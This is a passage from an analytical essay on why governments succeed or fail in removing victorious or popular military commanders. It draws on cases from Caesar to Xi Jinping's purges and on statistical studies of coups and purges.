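Ivan Popov commanded the 58th Army, which helped hold the southern front against Ukraine's offensive in 2023. He lost his command that July after complaining about losses and the lack of support for his men. Police arrested him in May 2024 over money intended for fortifications. The authorities refused his request to return to the front, and in April 2025 a military court stripped him of his rank and sentenced him to five years in prison.

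Sergei Surovikin led the whole invasion force for three months from October 2022, and pro-Kremlin writers named Russia's main defensive line after him. He disappeared from public view after the mutiny of June 2023, in which Yevgeny Prigozhin's Wagner mercenaries marched towards Moscow, and then lost his command of the aerospace forces. In February 2025 a member of parliament said that he was "somewhere in Africa". (Ukraine made its own dismissed commander, Valerii Zaluzhny, ambassador in London.)

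Borogan and Soldatov write that Popov's popularity "doomed him", but this is their inference. He had also criticised his superiors, and he was arrested during a wider series of corruption cases that caught several defence officials with no popular following. Surovikin had links to Wagner, so Putin could have distrusted him even if he had not been popular. There is stronger evidence that Putin gives popular veterans little power. In the same article, Borogan and Soldatov report that a programme to train veterans for government jobs had accepted only 83 of more than 44,000 applicants. The one veteran they count as a success got a senior post with status but, in their view, no real power.

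China has removed higher-ranking officers. On 24 January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, China's most senior general, for unspecified violations of law and political discipline. Sudduth (2026), in *Double-Edged Swords*, counts him as the fifth general Xi Jinping has removed since 2022 from the six on the Central Military Commission, which controls the armed forces. Liu Zhenli, the chief of the commission's joint staff, was removed at the same time. Dozens of other senior officers have also been removed.

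These officers were not credited with a victory as Zhukov was, since China has not fought a major war for decades. Zhang and Liu were unusual in having any combat experience, which came from the border conflict with Vietnam that began in 1979. The cases are therefore better evidence of how an authoritarian leader removes powerful generals than of how he removes war heroes.

Sudduth's account of how such removals work would fit Zhukov's case well. A dismissed officer can no longer plan with his equals at meetings or reward his subordinates, and the public accusation makes others afraid to be seen with him. Sudduth says Xi's reasons for removing Zhang, whom observers had considered a close ally, remain unclear, but suggests that leaving a respected general in a powerful post for long is itself a risk. If that was the reason, Zhang need not have done anything disloyal. The official charge may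 also be partly true, but outsiders can't test it.

Sudduth expects China to need several years to replace the experience it has lost through this policy, and thinks officers who fear dismissal will tell Xi what he wants to hear. Saddam Hussein had a similar problem in the Iran–Iraq War, and began promoting officers on merit towards the end because he was afraid of losing.

### An election and a closed meeting

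Labour could praise Churchill for winning the war and still argue that peacetime government was a different job. Stalin and Khrushchev could not argue this about Zhukov, because his job after the war was still to run the army. They also did not want to admit that they feared him. So they attacked his credit for the victory, which could work only as long as they controlled the press.

An election also settles the matter in public. Everyone could see on 26 July that Churchill had lost and that he accepted the result. But no one can order the result, and if voters had felt as they did in 1918, they would have kept him. A government that urgently needed to remove a dangerous hero could not rely on an election. A closed party meeting can remove a chosen person within days if the leader already controls the police, the press and the senior officers. But the accused gets no fair hearing, so the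 public cannot tell whether the removal was justified or motivated by jealousy.

| Condition | Churchill, 1945 | Zhukov, 1946 | Zhukov, 1957 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Met, and decisive | Met in form, but Stalin's power mattered more | Met, and Khrushchev took care to use the party's procedures |
| Obedience of the force | Hardly tested | Met, largely through fear | Met, after Khrushchev had secured the marshals |
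| Ready successor | Met, by Attlee | Met, by Konev | Met, by Malinovsky |
| Political cost | Does not really apply, since the voters did the removing | Low | Low |
| Safe exit | Met | Doubtful | Met, though Zhukov had no promise of it beforehand |

A successor was ready each time, but this condition was easy to meet in peacetime because Konev and Malinovsky, unlike Burnside, did not have to win a battle the following month.

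Zhukov's behaviour in 1946 counts against the idea that a commander needs a safe exit before he will go. Three of the first five Soviet marshals had died in Stalin's purges of the 1930s, so he had good reason to expect prison or worse, and he still went to Odessa. The acceptance inequality can explain this if his chance of successful resistance was close to zero, which seems likely in a country where the police had already arrested the head of the air force. He might have had a better chance as defence minister in October 1957, but Khrushchev had reduced it before Zhukov knew there was anything to resist.

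## Victorious armies that took power, and one that did not

Khrushchev moved against Zhukov in secret, but the Roman Senate argued in public about Julius Caesar's command for more than a year, and Caesar used the time to prepare. His is one of four cases in which a government could not remove victorious commanders or did not dare to try. The American army of 1783 went home, although it had some of the same grievances.

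### Caesar and the Senate, 50–49 BC

Caesar had governed Gaul since 58 BC and conquered all of it. The Senate had voted 55 days of public thanksgiving for his victories, more than any general had received before. The republic gave him his first legions, but according to Suetonius's *Divus Julius*, a biography written about 170 years later, he raised others at his own expense. Caesar also doubled the legions' pay permanently and sometimes gave each man a slave and a piece of land, so the soldiers owed much of their income to him rather than to the Senate.

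In 51 BC the consul Marcus Marcellus proposed replacing Caesar early, arguing that the war was over and a victorious army ought to disband. Marcellus's legal case was weaker than it sounds. Morstein-Marx (2007), in *Caesar's Alleged Fear of Prosecution and His Ratio Absentis*, thinks the law extending Caesar's command may never have set an end date. A separate law of 52 BC let Caesar stand for a second consulship without coming to Rome, and he claimed that this entitled him to keep his army until the election. Any of the ten tribunes could also veto a Senate decree, and Caesar had bribed one of them, Curio.

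Curio proposed that Caesar and his rival Pompey should both give up their armies. The Senate finally voted on this in December 50 BC and supported it by 370 votes to 22. But the people who controlled the Senate's business wanted to disarm only Caesar. The presiding consul dismissed the meeting, and soon afterwards he handed Pompey a sword and told him to march against Caesar.

Caesar then offered to give up eight legions and most of Gaul if he could keep two legions until the election. Pompey was willing, but the consuls refused. In early January the Senate resolved that Caesar must disband his army by a fixed date or become a public enemy. Two tribunes vetoed the resolution, and the Senate responded with an emergency decree on 7 January. The tribunes fled to Caesar.

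Caesar had only one legion, the Thirteenth, with him at the time. In *Civil War Book 1.1-30*, he writes that he asked the men to defend the reputation of the general they had served under for nine years, and that they shouted back that they would avenge him and the tribunes. Suetonius adds in *The Life of Julius Caesar, 29–36* (a newer translation) that Caesar kept pointing to his ring as he spoke, and that men at the back, who could see him but not hear him, thought he was promising each of them a fortune.

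Pompey had misjudged these soldiers. Officers who had collected two legions from Caesar the previous year told him that Caesar's remaining troops were exhausted and would change sides once they crossed the Alps, so he made few preparations. Lucius Domitius, whom the Senate had chosen to succeed Caesar, never took command of the legions. Caesar captured him at Corfinium, in central Italy, and took over his troops.

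Caesar's soldiers were loyal, but their loyalty depended partly on money. Suetonius says that they offered to serve without pay when the war began and that not one deserted. Yet the Ninth Legion mutinied within the year because Caesar had not paid a promised bonus. Dio says that when Caesar reached Rome, his men cut through the bolt on the treasury door and took all the money (*Roman History* 41.17). Suetonius reports that each veteran infantryman received 24,000 sesterces after the war. A legionary probably earned about 900 a year, so this was roughly 27 years' pay.

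Historians disagree about what Caesar would have faced if he had obeyed, but the usual view is that he expected prosecution. His enemy Cato had sworn to impeach him as soon as he disbanded his army. After beating Pompey at Pharsalus in 48 BC, Caesar reportedly looked at the dead and said he would have been condemned if he had not turned to his army for help.

Morstein-Marx rejects the explanation that Caesar went to war to avoid prosecution, though he lists many historians who hold some version of it. He argues that Cato had threatened to prosecute Caesar for years without result, and that a jury was unlikely to convict the conqueror of Gaul with a friendly crowd outside. Caesar's own account of the war is full of grievances but does not mention a trial, and Morstein-Marx reads the remark at Pharsalus as an excuse for the citizens killed there. In late January 49 BC, Caesar offered to give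 up his right to stand for election in his absence, which would have exposed him to prosecution.

Most of this is persuasive, but the last argument seems weaker, because by late January Caesar was overrunning Italy and had much less to fear from a court than in December. In *No Return*, Morstein-Marx (2021) again calls the prosecution theory ill-founded.

If Morstein-Marx is right, Caesar fought to avoid humiliation, because he thought his victories had earned him a triumph and a second consulship. The value of retirement in the acceptance inequality can therefore be very low for a general even if nobody plans to put him on trial. On this reading, the Senate could not have satisfied Caesar with immunity alone, because he wanted high office. By December, Pompey thought that Caesar as consul would be worse than a civil war.

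### The New Model Army, 1647–1653

The English Parliament had already removed some of its best-known commanders without trouble. In April 1645, during its war against Charles I, it made members of both houses, including the earls of Essex and Manchester, give up their commands. Parliament later let Oliver Cromwell keep his. The New Model Army, which Parliament created that year, had beaten the king by the summer of 1646 under Sir Thomas Fairfax, with Cromwell leading the cavalry.

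Many people now wanted to be rid of the army because it was expensive and its unpaid soldiers took food and lodging from civilians. Early in 1647 the majority in Parliament, led by Denzil Holles, planned to disband most of the infantry and send other regiments to Ireland. Parliament owed the infantry about 18 weeks' pay and the cavalry about 43. It offered six weeks' pay, and later eight.

The soldiers also wanted legal protection, since a man who had seized a horse during the war could be taken to court for theft once he was a civilian. When they drew up a petition in March, Parliament declared that anyone who went on promoting it was an enemy of the state. This was probably Holles's worst mistake, because it gave every regiment the same grievance and suggested that Parliament might punish soldiers who had gone home and could no longer defend themselves. The post-war commitment problem was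 unusually severe because Parliament was already failing to pay wages it owed.

That spring, eight cavalry regiments elected representatives, known as agitators, and other regiments soon did the same. Parliament tried to disband the infantry one regiment at a time, at separate places, beginning on 1 June with Fairfax's own. This was a sensible way to stop the men from acting together, but Fairfax's regiment marched off to join the rest of the army. On 4 and 5 June the regiments met near Newmarket and agreed to the Solemn Engagement, a declaration that they would not disband until a council of senior officers and elected representatives decided that the terms were satisfactory.

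Singh's account of coups helps explain why this worked. A soldier who was the only one refusing to disband would have been a mutineer, but after Newmarket each man had seen thousands of others promise to refuse as well.

During the same days, a cavalry detachment took the king from Parliament's custody. In late July a London crowd invaded the House of Commons, and the Speaker and some members fled to the army. The army marched into the capital in August and restored them, so it could now say that it was protecting Parliament.

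The army became harder to hold together as its members argued about what to do with their power. At Putney that autumn, radicals called for something close to votes for all men. In November, some soldiers at Corkbush Field refused to sign a declaration of loyalty to Fairfax and the army's council, and the generals had one of them, Private Richard Arnold, shot. The officers had got rid of the agitators by the end of 1648.

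By then the army had won a second war against the king, and Parliament was still negotiating with him. On 6 December 1648 Colonel Thomas Pride stood at the door of the Commons with soldiers and a list of names. The soldiers arrested about 45 members and turned away many more. The remaining members, later nicknamed the Rump, put the king on trial and abolished the monarchy.

The Rump lasted until 20 April 1653, when Cromwell brought in musketeers and expelled it. He said its members wanted to prolong their own power. Historians cannot check this properly, because he took away the bill on new elections that they were debating when he arrived, and no copy survives. By the end of the year he was head of state, as Lord Protector.

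Dismissing a single general would probably not have saved Parliament. Fairfax was popular, but in 1647 he was following his army as much as leading it. When he resigned in 1650 because he did not want to invade Scotland, Cromwell took over and the army carried on as before. The army was loyal mainly to itself. Caesar's legions are a better example of soldiers who followed one man.

The same army eventually disbanded. In October 1659 a restored Rump dismissed General John Lambert and eight other officers, and the next day Lambert's soldiers kept its members out of the building. But within a year a new Parliament had brought back the monarchy, passed a broad pardon and voted the army its full arrears, and nearly all the regiments went home. This suggests that a more generous offer might have worked in 1647, but does not prove it, because by 1660 the officers had split into factions and George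 Monck, who commanded the strongest force in the country, was on Parliament's side.

### Hindenburg and Ludendorff, 1916–1918

Paul von Hindenburg and Erich Ludendorff never staged a coup. They got their way mostly by threatening to resign.

In August 1914 Hindenburg, a retired general of 66, took command of the German army in East Prussia with Ludendorff as his chief of staff. Within days his troops had destroyed a Russian army at Tannenberg and taken about 90,000 prisoners. Staff officers, especially Max Hoffmann, had begun carrying out much of the plan before the two arrived, but Hindenburg got most of the public credit. Towns put up wooden statues of him, and people donated to the war effort by buying nails to hammer into them.

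Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, the head of the civilian government, helped them rise. In August 1916 he supported giving Hindenburg the supreme command, partly because he hoped that a popular hero could persuade Germans to accept a compromise peace. Instead, in January 1917 the generals pushed through unrestricted submarine warfare, which Bethmann Hollweg had long resisted for fear it would bring the United States into the war. The United States declared war in April.

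In July 1917 a majority in the Reichstag, the German parliament, was preparing a resolution calling for a negotiated peace, and Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg had persuaded Kaiser Wilhelm II to promise equal voting rights in Prussia. On 12 July Hindenburg and Ludendorff told the Kaiser that they would resign if the chancellor stayed. Bethmann Hollweg resigned the next day. His successor, Georg Michaelis, was a little-known official whom the generals found acceptable.

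The Kaiser had clear legal authority to appoint and dismiss both generals and chancellors. The state paid the troops, who had sworn an oath to him, and there is no sign that they would have mutinied to keep Hindenburg. Both generals could also expect an honourable retirement. These conditions seemed to favour removal, but the Kaiser did not attempt it. He feared what the public would think of a monarch who had lost the victor of Tannenberg in the middle of a war, and he had no other general with a comparable reputation.

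The generals' threat to resign was only one reason Bethmann Hollweg fell. He had lost the support of most of the Reichstag parties, including some that wanted peace, and the Crown Prince was working against him. A chancellor with a solid majority might have survived. But threatening to resign worked again for the generals in January 1918, when they forced out the head of the Kaiser's civil cabinet, and that summer, when the foreign secretary lost his post after saying publicly that Germany could not end the war by military means alone.

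The two men had a veto over policies and officials more than control of the whole government. They did not take over the chancellorship, and the Reichstag passed its peace resolution over their objections. Historians often call this period a military dictatorship, which is a little too strong.

Ludendorff lost his position only after Germany had started to lose the war. His spring offensives failed, and on 29 September 1918 he told the Kaiser that Germany needed an armistice at once. A new chancellor, Prince Max of Baden, opened negotiations. In late October Ludendorff changed his mind, and the high command issued an order telling the troops to fight on. Prince Max then told the Kaiser that the cabinet would resign unless Ludendorff went, using the same kind of threat the generals had used. The Kaiser accepted Ludendorff's resignation on 26 October, and Wilhelm Groener took his place.

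Hindenburg offered to resign along with Ludendorff, but the Kaiser ordered him to stay. Although the two had shared responsibility for their decisions, Hindenburg kept his reputation. In 1919 he told a parliamentary inquiry that the army had been "stabbed in the back", a false story that blamed civilians for the defeat. Voters elected him president in 1925, and in 1933 he appointed Hitler chancellor. (Philippe Pétain, the hero of Verdun, also became a head of state, in defeated France.) Kedziora and Stone assume in their model that each defeat lowers a general's standing. Hindenburg's standing survived the loss of the war, perhaps because the public could blame Ludendorff, the politicians or the revolution.

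### Algeria, 1962–1965

Algeria's National Liberation Front fought France from 1954 to 1962 with two rather separate armies. Guerrillas inside the country did most of the fighting and suffered heavy losses. A conventional army formed in Tunisia and Morocco, where French border defences kept most of it out of the war. By 1962 it had roughly 30,000 men, with better weapons and training than the surviving guerrillas. The Front paid for it with contributions from Algerian workers in France and aid from friendly governments. Colonel Houari Boumediene was this army's chief of staff from 1960.

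On 30 June 1962, days before independence, the Front's provisional government dismissed Boumediene and two of his deputies. He ignored the order. Ahmed Ben Bella, the best-known of the leaders France had recently released from prison, had quarrelled with the provisional government and needed an army, so he declared the dismissal invalid. That summer Boumediene's troops advanced on Algiers and fought guerrilla units in their way. The fighting killed hundreds of people, perhaps more than a thousand. Crowds protested that seven years of war were enough. In September the troops entered the capital, and Ben Bella became prime minister with Boumediene as his defence minister.

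Boumediene was not a popular hero, and the guerrillas had a better claim to have won the war. His army shared the credit for victory as part of the independence movement, but it won the struggle for power because, unlike its rivals, it was intact. The case is therefore weak evidence about fame and better evidence about what happens when a government dismisses the commander of the only organised force in a new country. The provisional government had no such force and very little time to win over the colonels.

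Over the next three years Ben Bella tried to weaken Boumediene by removing his allies. He took powers away from ministers in the Oujda group, which had formed around Boumediene in Morocco during the war. He also made Tahar Zbiri, a former guerrilla commander, chief of staff, apparently as a counterweight. In late May 1965 he moved against the foreign minister, Abdelaziz Bouteflika, another member of the group.

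Boumediene could reasonably expect to be next. On the night of 19 June, soldiers arrested Ben Bella. Zbiri, who was supposed to be a counterweight to Boumediene, was one of their leaders. The state was paying the army by then, but that did not give the president control of it. Boumediene ruled until he died in 1978 and kept Ben Bella locked up throughout.

Removing a commander's friends one at a time avoids a single order that the army might reject, but it also warns the commander. Stalin used a similar approach against Zhukov in 1946, but he controlled the secret police and could arrest anyone who objected. Ben Bella had no comparable force. When Zbiri tried to overthrow Boumediene in December 1967, most of the army stayed with the government, and aircraft attacked Zbiri's tanks on their way to the capital.

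### Newburgh, 1783

The American army beat the British at Yorktown in October 1781 and was still waiting for a peace treaty in the winter of 1782–83. About 7,000 soldiers were living in log huts near Newburgh, New York, where George Washington had his headquarters. Congress owed them many months of pay. In 1780 it had promised the officers half pay for life, but it could not levy taxes and depended on contributions from the states, so few officers expected to receive the money.

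In December a group of officers took a petition to Congress in Philadelphia. Some politicians there wanted national taxes and hoped that an angry army would frighten the states into agreeing. On 10 March 1783 two anonymous papers circulated in the camp. One called a meeting of officers. The other, reproduced in Teaching American History's *The Newburgh Address*, came from a "fellow soldier" who told the officers that his future might be as desperate as theirs. He proposed that they refuse to disband if peace came without a settlement, or withdraw to the wilderness and leave the country undefended if the war went on. The author was probably John Armstrong, an aide to General Horatio Gates. Historians still disagree about whether anyone seriously planned a coup.

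Washington cancelled the unofficial meeting, called one of his own for 15 March and turned up unexpectedly. He called the anonymous summons "unmilitary" and "subversive of all order and discipline", and promised to press the officers' case with Congress. Then he took out a letter from a congressman, had trouble reading it, and put on glasses that most of the men had never seen him wear. He apologised, saying he had grown grey in their service and was now going blind. Some of the officers wept. Captain Samuel Shaw described the effect in *An Officer's Account of Washington's Remarks*. After Washington left, the officers voted to express their confidence in Congress and rejected the anonymous proposals.

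A week later Congress replaced the promise of half pay for life with five years' full pay. In June, before the final treaty, it began sending soldiers home on leave in small groups. Washington resigned his commission on 23 December 1783, a month after the British left New York, and went back to his plantation in Virginia.

Washington's conduct is the most popular explanation, and a strong one. When an officer suggested in 1782 that he might become king, he angrily rejected the idea. At Newburgh he used his standing with the army to support a government that had treated it badly, much as McClellan did on a smaller scale in 1862. Without him, or under a commander who encouraged them, the officers could easily have voted to stay under arms. But his example doesn't explain everything. In June 1783, about 400 soldiers, most of them from Pennsylvania regiments and presumably aware of his views,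 surrounded the building where Congress was meeting and demanded their pay.

The promise of pay mattered less than it may seem. The new offer came after the officers had voted, so at the meeting they had only Washington's word that he would press their case. They may have trusted him when they did not trust Congress, which would partly solve the commitment problem. But the officers got their five years' pay in certificates, which lost most of their value, and many sold them cheaply. The soldiers who went home in June mostly left with paper promises too. Once these men were no longer an army, Congress treated them about as badly as the officers had feared.

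The army was also too weak to gain much by rebelling. It could have scattered Congress, as the 400 mutineers roughly did when the members left Philadelphia for Princeton. But Congress had no money to seize and no power to raise any. To collect its pay by force, the army would have had to take control of thirteen state governments, each with its own militia, while the British still held New York. The English army had much more to gain by seizing Parliament in 1648, because Parliament had a working system of taxation.

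The army's weakness probably explains why nobody had a convincing plan for taking power. It doesn't explain as well why the officers dropped the milder threat of refusing to disband, which was easy to make and might have worked. Washington's intervention seems to have been the main reason they dropped it. But nobody at Newburgh was trying to remove Washington. He restrained an army with a grievance and later left of his own accord, so the case doesn't show how the army would have reacted if Congress had dismissed him in 1783 and sent Gates to replace him.

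### How these cases differ from successful removals

The table shows whether the five conditions held when each government most needed them. That was July 1917 for Germany and June 1962 for Algeria.

| Condition | Caesar | New Model Army, 1647 | Hindenburg and Ludendorff | Boumediene | Newburgh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Disputed | Met at first | Met, but not used | Disputed | Met |
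| Obedience of the force | Not met | Not met | Probably met | Not met | Doubtful until Washington spoke |
| Ready successor | Named, but never took command | Hardly relevant, since Parliament wanted a smaller army | Not met, in the Kaiser's view | Not met | Not needed |
| Political cost | High, since most senators wanted a compromise | Low among civilians | Very high | Unclear | Not tested |
| Safe exit | Not met, in Caesar's view | Not met for the soldiers | Met | Doubtful | Met for Washington, poor for his men |

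In all four failures the civilians were divided, and some of them gave the army political cover. Caesar had the tribunes, the New Model Army had the Speaker and the members of Parliament who fled to it, the German generals had the Kaiser and the conservative parties, and Boumediene had Ben Bella. MacArthur had many allies in Congress, but none of them had the authority to countermand Truman's order. Failure does not require divided civilians, since Musharraf's generals acted in 1999 without a rival prime minister to back them.

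Soldiers also had much more to lose in some cases than in others. McClellan's men were sorry to see him go, but their wages did not depend on him. Caesar's soldiers expected bonuses and land from their general, much as Sulla's had expected plunder. The New Model Army was defending its claim to back pay and its protection from the courts. A government that pays its troops reliably probably has less to fear from a popular commander, though Algeria's government was paying its troops reliably by 1965 and still fell.

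How much warning a commander or army gets also seems to matter. Caesar and the New Model Army both had time to organise, and Boumediene had three weeks between Ben Bella's move against Bouteflika and the coup. McClellan, by contrast, read the order removing him with his successor standing in front of him.

Germany fits none of this very well. The soldiers had no special stake in keeping Hindenburg, but public opinion and the lack of a credible replacement made him hard to remove. Truman also faced public anger over removing MacArthur, but he had Ridgway to replace him.

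With five conditions and so few cases, a pattern could easily appear by chance. Historians remember these armies because they defied their governments, or nearly did, and pay less attention to armies that went home quietly. After the American Civil War, the Union discharged about 800,000 soldiers in roughly six months, and the army did not try to take power, even though its generals included men as celebrated as Ulysses Grant and William Sherman. A fair comparison would include many more demobilisations of that kind. The evidence is also uneven, since Caesar himself wrote one of the main sources on his case.

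In 1917 the Kaiser thought he could not do without Hindenburg, but he never tried, so nobody knows whether he was right.

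## Statistical studies of coups, purges and dismissals

Political scientists and economists have counted coups, purges and dismissals under hundreds of rulers, many of them little known. These counts show what usually happens better than a few famous cases can. But the studies rarely record whether the public credited an officer with a victory, so they apply only indirectly to popular commanders.

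### War and the risk of a coup

A long war against another country seems to protect a government from coups by its own officers. In *When War Helps Civil–military Relations*, Talmadge and Piplani (2016) used event history modelling, which estimates how circumstances change the chance of an event over time. They found that coup risk falls as a war between states continues, and found no evidence that war raises it. They attribute this to long wars closing off many of the ways in which elites plot and carry out coups.

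McMahon and Slantchev also expected war to keep officers loyal, though for a different reason. Neither paper measures how quickly the protection fades after the war.

*Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* (Sudduth 2016) uses another dataset and gives a much less certain answer. It covers dictators from 1969 to 2003 and includes interstate war as a background variable. Its estimates for war are compatible with anything from a fall of about four-fifths in the odds of a successful coup to a fourfold rise. It counts only successful coups and does not separate long wars from short ones, so its result neither confirms nor contradicts Talmadge and Piplani's.

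Civil wars, by contrast, make coup attempts more likely but less likely to succeed, according to Bell and Sudduth's *The causes and outcomes of coup during civil war*. In *Who Punishes the Leader?*, Sudduth (2021) puts the increase in attempts at about 82% relative to peacetime. Nearly one in four coup attempts since 1950 took place during a civil war.

Bell and Sudduth also found that the risk of a coup is much higher when the rebels are strong. This is some evidence against the idea that a grave threat keeps officers loyal, at least when the threat comes from inside the country. Paine's argument that a professional army can often survive a change of regime may partly explain the higher risk. Weak governments probably also attract both rebels and coup plotters, so the war may not be causing all the extra coups.

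Sudduth (2021) studied who led wartime coup attempts from 1989 to 2015. When a leader responsible for a war is losing it, the attempts tend to come from outside the ruling group, often from junior and middle-ranking officers doing the fighting. In Sierra Leone in 1992, Captain Valentine Strasser and other junior officers overthrew Joseph Momoh, who had sent them to fight without enough weapons, training or pay. Leaders who inherited a war face more danger from their own inner circle, partly because insiders disagree about the terms of a settlement.

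None of this covers the months after a victory. The nearest evidence on coups comes from civil wars that ended in a deal. Civil War Paths' *Power-sharing and the risks of coups in post-conflict settings* cites a finding by the political scientist Peter White that coup risk doubles in the year after a civil war peace agreement. White (2020), in *The Perils of Peace*, argues that the agreements themselves raise the risk. They often require the army to take in former rebels, as in Nepal in 2006, where the army chief publicly refused. A victorious army does not have to take in its former enemies, so this figure may be a poor guide to coup risk after a victory.

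White's dissertation, *Crises and Crisis Generations*, reports that armies withdraw from government faster after international crises that end in defeat or stalemate. Armies that win would then keep their political positions longer, which fits the idea that victory makes officers harder to remove. However, many international crises never become wars, and an army can hold cabinet seats without being willing to defend a particular general.

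### When dictators purge

Sudduth (2016) argues that rulers purge their officers when the danger of a coup is temporarily low. Many scholars had assumed that rulers do so when they most fear a coup. In her view, a purge is most dangerous at that point, because officers who expect to lose their positions have a reason to act first.

Her model has two periods. In the first, a coup would succeed with probability p₁. The ruler chooses the severity of the purge, c, and the remaining elites either accept it or attempt a coup at once. If they accept, a coup in the second period would succeed with probability p₂/(1 + c), where p₂ is the probability without a purge. They accept as long as p₂/(1 + c) is at least p₁.

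Suppose the elites would have a 20% chance of success now and a 50% chance next year. The ruler can purge them until next year's chance falls to 20% (c = 1.5), and they will still prefer to wait. The purge makes their temporary weakness permanent. But if they have a 50% chance now and expect only 40% next year, they prefer to act now even if he does not purge them.

Sudduth does not apply the model to victories, but a general who has just won a war fits the second situation, where waiting makes him weaker. He may have a large army and a great deal of public support, and he can expect to lose much of both as the soldiers go home. A ruler would do better to leave him alone until the army has shrunk, but an ambitious general would know this too. Sudduth notes that a ruler might try to buy off temporarily strong elites, although earlier work shows that bargaining breaks down when large shifts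 in power happen quickly.

To test the theory, Sudduth used news reports to record military purges by 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries from 1969 to 2003. She counted a removal as a purge if the officer, or the civilian in charge of the security forces, was popular with other elites, had criticised the ruler's policies or was suspected of plotting. She tried to exclude dismissals for simple incompetence. Purges occurred in 320 of 3,200 leader-years, or 10%.

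She needed periods when elites were temporarily weak, so she chose the first years after a successful coup. Such a coup shows that enough armed men support the new ruler, so others hesitate to challenge him. In her regressions, rulers in their first year after taking power by coup had about a third of the odds of losing power to another coup, and about three times the odds of carrying out a purge, compared with other new dictators. The difference in purges mostly disappeared within ten years.

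One of her examples is Sudan, where Gaafar Nimeiry took power in a coup in 1969 and a few months later dismissed three of the officers who had helped him. One of them, Major el Atta, later attempted a coup. Other officers refused to join him, and Nimeiry had him executed.

Sudduth also compared each leader's estimated coup risk with the usual level in his country. Leaders purged more often, and removed more senior officers, when the risk was below that level. This evidence is weaker than it looks because she estimated the risk partly from how and when each ruler took power, which were also the main variables in her first test.

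Wartime purges also fit Sudduth's argument. The odds of a purge were nearly twice as high in years when a country was fighting an interstate war, though this estimate is no longer statistically significant when she excludes purges of people connected with the previous government. If Talmadge and Piplani are right that war makes coups harder, war may also give rulers a good opportunity to purge. Sudduth mentions Samuel Huntington's suggestion that war provides a pretext for promoting loyalists.

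*Purging Militaries* introduces a larger dataset that extends Sudduth's work to 1,007 purges by 566 leaders in 116 countries between 1965 and 2005. It includes dismissals for any reason and records the apparent reason, the rank of the officers, the size of the purge and whether it involved arrest, prison or killing. In most regions, about a quarter of authoritarian countries had at least one purge in a given year, far more than Sudduth's 10%, mainly because the definition is broader. Most of the leaders never used violence in a purge.

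The dataset is based on news reports, so it probably misses some quiet transfers like Zhukov's to Odessa. It also covers no democracies. Its closest measure of fame is a category for rivals who were popular with other elites, which is different from popularity with the public. Identifying the war heroes would require going through the 1,007 cases again.

### Which officers rulers remove

The founders of Chinese dynasties had to deal with the generals who had won them an empire. Wong and Chan (2021), in *Determinants of political purges in autocracies*, collected biographies of men who had served the founding emperors of seven dynasties. They used competing risks models, which account for men who died naturally and so could no longer be purged. Men with more battles behind them faced a lower risk of execution, while those who had held command faced a higher one.

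The difference between battles and command may arise because a long record of fighting shows a ruler that a man is useful, while a command gives him soldiers who might follow him against the throne. If so, emperors mainly feared the following, not the military record. Goldring and Matthews, two political scientists who study modern purges, doubt that these findings apply to modern regimes. Their doubt seems reasonable, since emperors did not have to deal with elections, newspapers or a professional officer corps. Still, this study of emperors is the only one here in which nearly all the men at risk had helped to win a war for the person who might remove them.

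Goldring and Matthews (2024), in *Brothers in Arms No Longer*, studied dictators who took power in coups that replaced the whole regime. Their sample covers 289 members of 32 ruling bodies between 1948 and 2000. The dictators were less likely to purge military commanders than civilians, probably because they needed the commanders for protection. But they were more likely to purge commanders who had played a leading part in the original coup. These men had already shown they were willing to overthrow a government.

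For example, Generals Hardan al-Tikriti and Salih Ammash helped Ahmed Hassan al-Bakr take power in the Iraqi coup of 1968, and he removed both within a few years. He exiled al-Tikriti, whom assassins killed in Kuwait a year later, and sent Ammash abroad as an ambassador.

*To Purge or Not to Purge?* (Goldring and Matthews, 2021) covers 16 regimes from 1922 to 2020 and finds that dictators were more likely to purge elites who took office when the regime was founded than those who joined later. The founders had their own supporters and had often bargained for their positions, while later arrivals owed their jobs to the dictator.

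Goldring and Matthews also found moderate evidence that dictators tended to imprison the founders they removed, especially rather than execute them. They argue that an exile can keep plotting and an executed man can become a martyr, but a prisoner is cut off from his friends. The Loop's *Political purges and their importance for dictators* adds that executions may make the surviving elites fear they will be next, while demotion alone may look weak. These arguments concern what is safest for the ruler after the removal. Before the removal, the prospect of prison makes a general more likely to resist, as in the acceptance inequality.

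Stalin's purge of 1937–38 is the best documented. *The Anatomy of the Great Terror* (Zakharov and Sonin, 2025) compiles biographies of the Red Army's high command and reports that the regime repressed over half of 1,844 officers of general rank and executed at least 780. Its abstract gives slightly different totals, with almost two-thirds of 1,863 officers arrested. Ethnic minorities and officers with foreign contacts were at greater risk.

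Zakharov and Sonin's most interesting finding is that, among officers of the same rank, the younger ones were much more likely to suffer repression. They treat youth as a sign of competence, because a man who becomes a general early has usually risen on merit. In 1941–42, when the Soviet Union was desperate for good commanders, younger officers were the ones who won promotion. This is suggestive, but age is a rough measure of competence, since a young general might also seem more ambitious or have more years in which to become a threat.

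Zakharov and Sonin conclude that Stalin was trying to prevent a possible coup, not reacting to a known plot. He spared many former subordinates of Marshal Tukhachevsky, the most famous victim, and the arrest of an officer's superior did little to predict the officer's own arrest. If Stalin had believed in a particular conspiracy, we would expect him to have gone after the main suspects' connections.

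Nobody in the army managed to stop the purge, even though it removed several of the country's most capable commanders. Stalin did not have equally good replacements, and his country suffered for this after the German invasion of 1941. At least 117 of those arrested were later released without conviction, and Stalin returned at least 95 of them to service.

### Why the record makes dismissal look safe

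Rulers choose whom to dismiss and when, and they have good reasons to avoid dismissing the officers most likely to resist. The recorded cases are therefore mostly dismissals that a ruler expected to survive. An invented example shows how much this can distort the results. Suppose 100 rulers would each like to dismiss a general, and they are fairly good at judging how much support the general has in the army.

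| | Generals with little support | Generals with strong support | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rulers who want a dismissal | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Chance that a dismissal causes a coup | 2% | 50% | |
| Dismissals that actually happen | 50 | 4 | 54 |
| Coups that follow | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Coups if every ruler went ahead | 1.2 | 20 | 21.2 |

A researcher who studied the 54 dismissals would find that 3 of them, or about 6%, were followed by coups. If every ruler had gone ahead with a dismissal, the figure would have been 21%. The true risk is 50% when the general has strong support, but only four of the 54 dismissals involved such a general.

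Adjusting for national income, military budgets or type of regime solves only part of the problem. A ruler may know that two corps commanders dislike the general, or that the general's old division has just moved to a distant province. The ruler uses that information to decide whether to dismiss the general, but datasets rarely include it.

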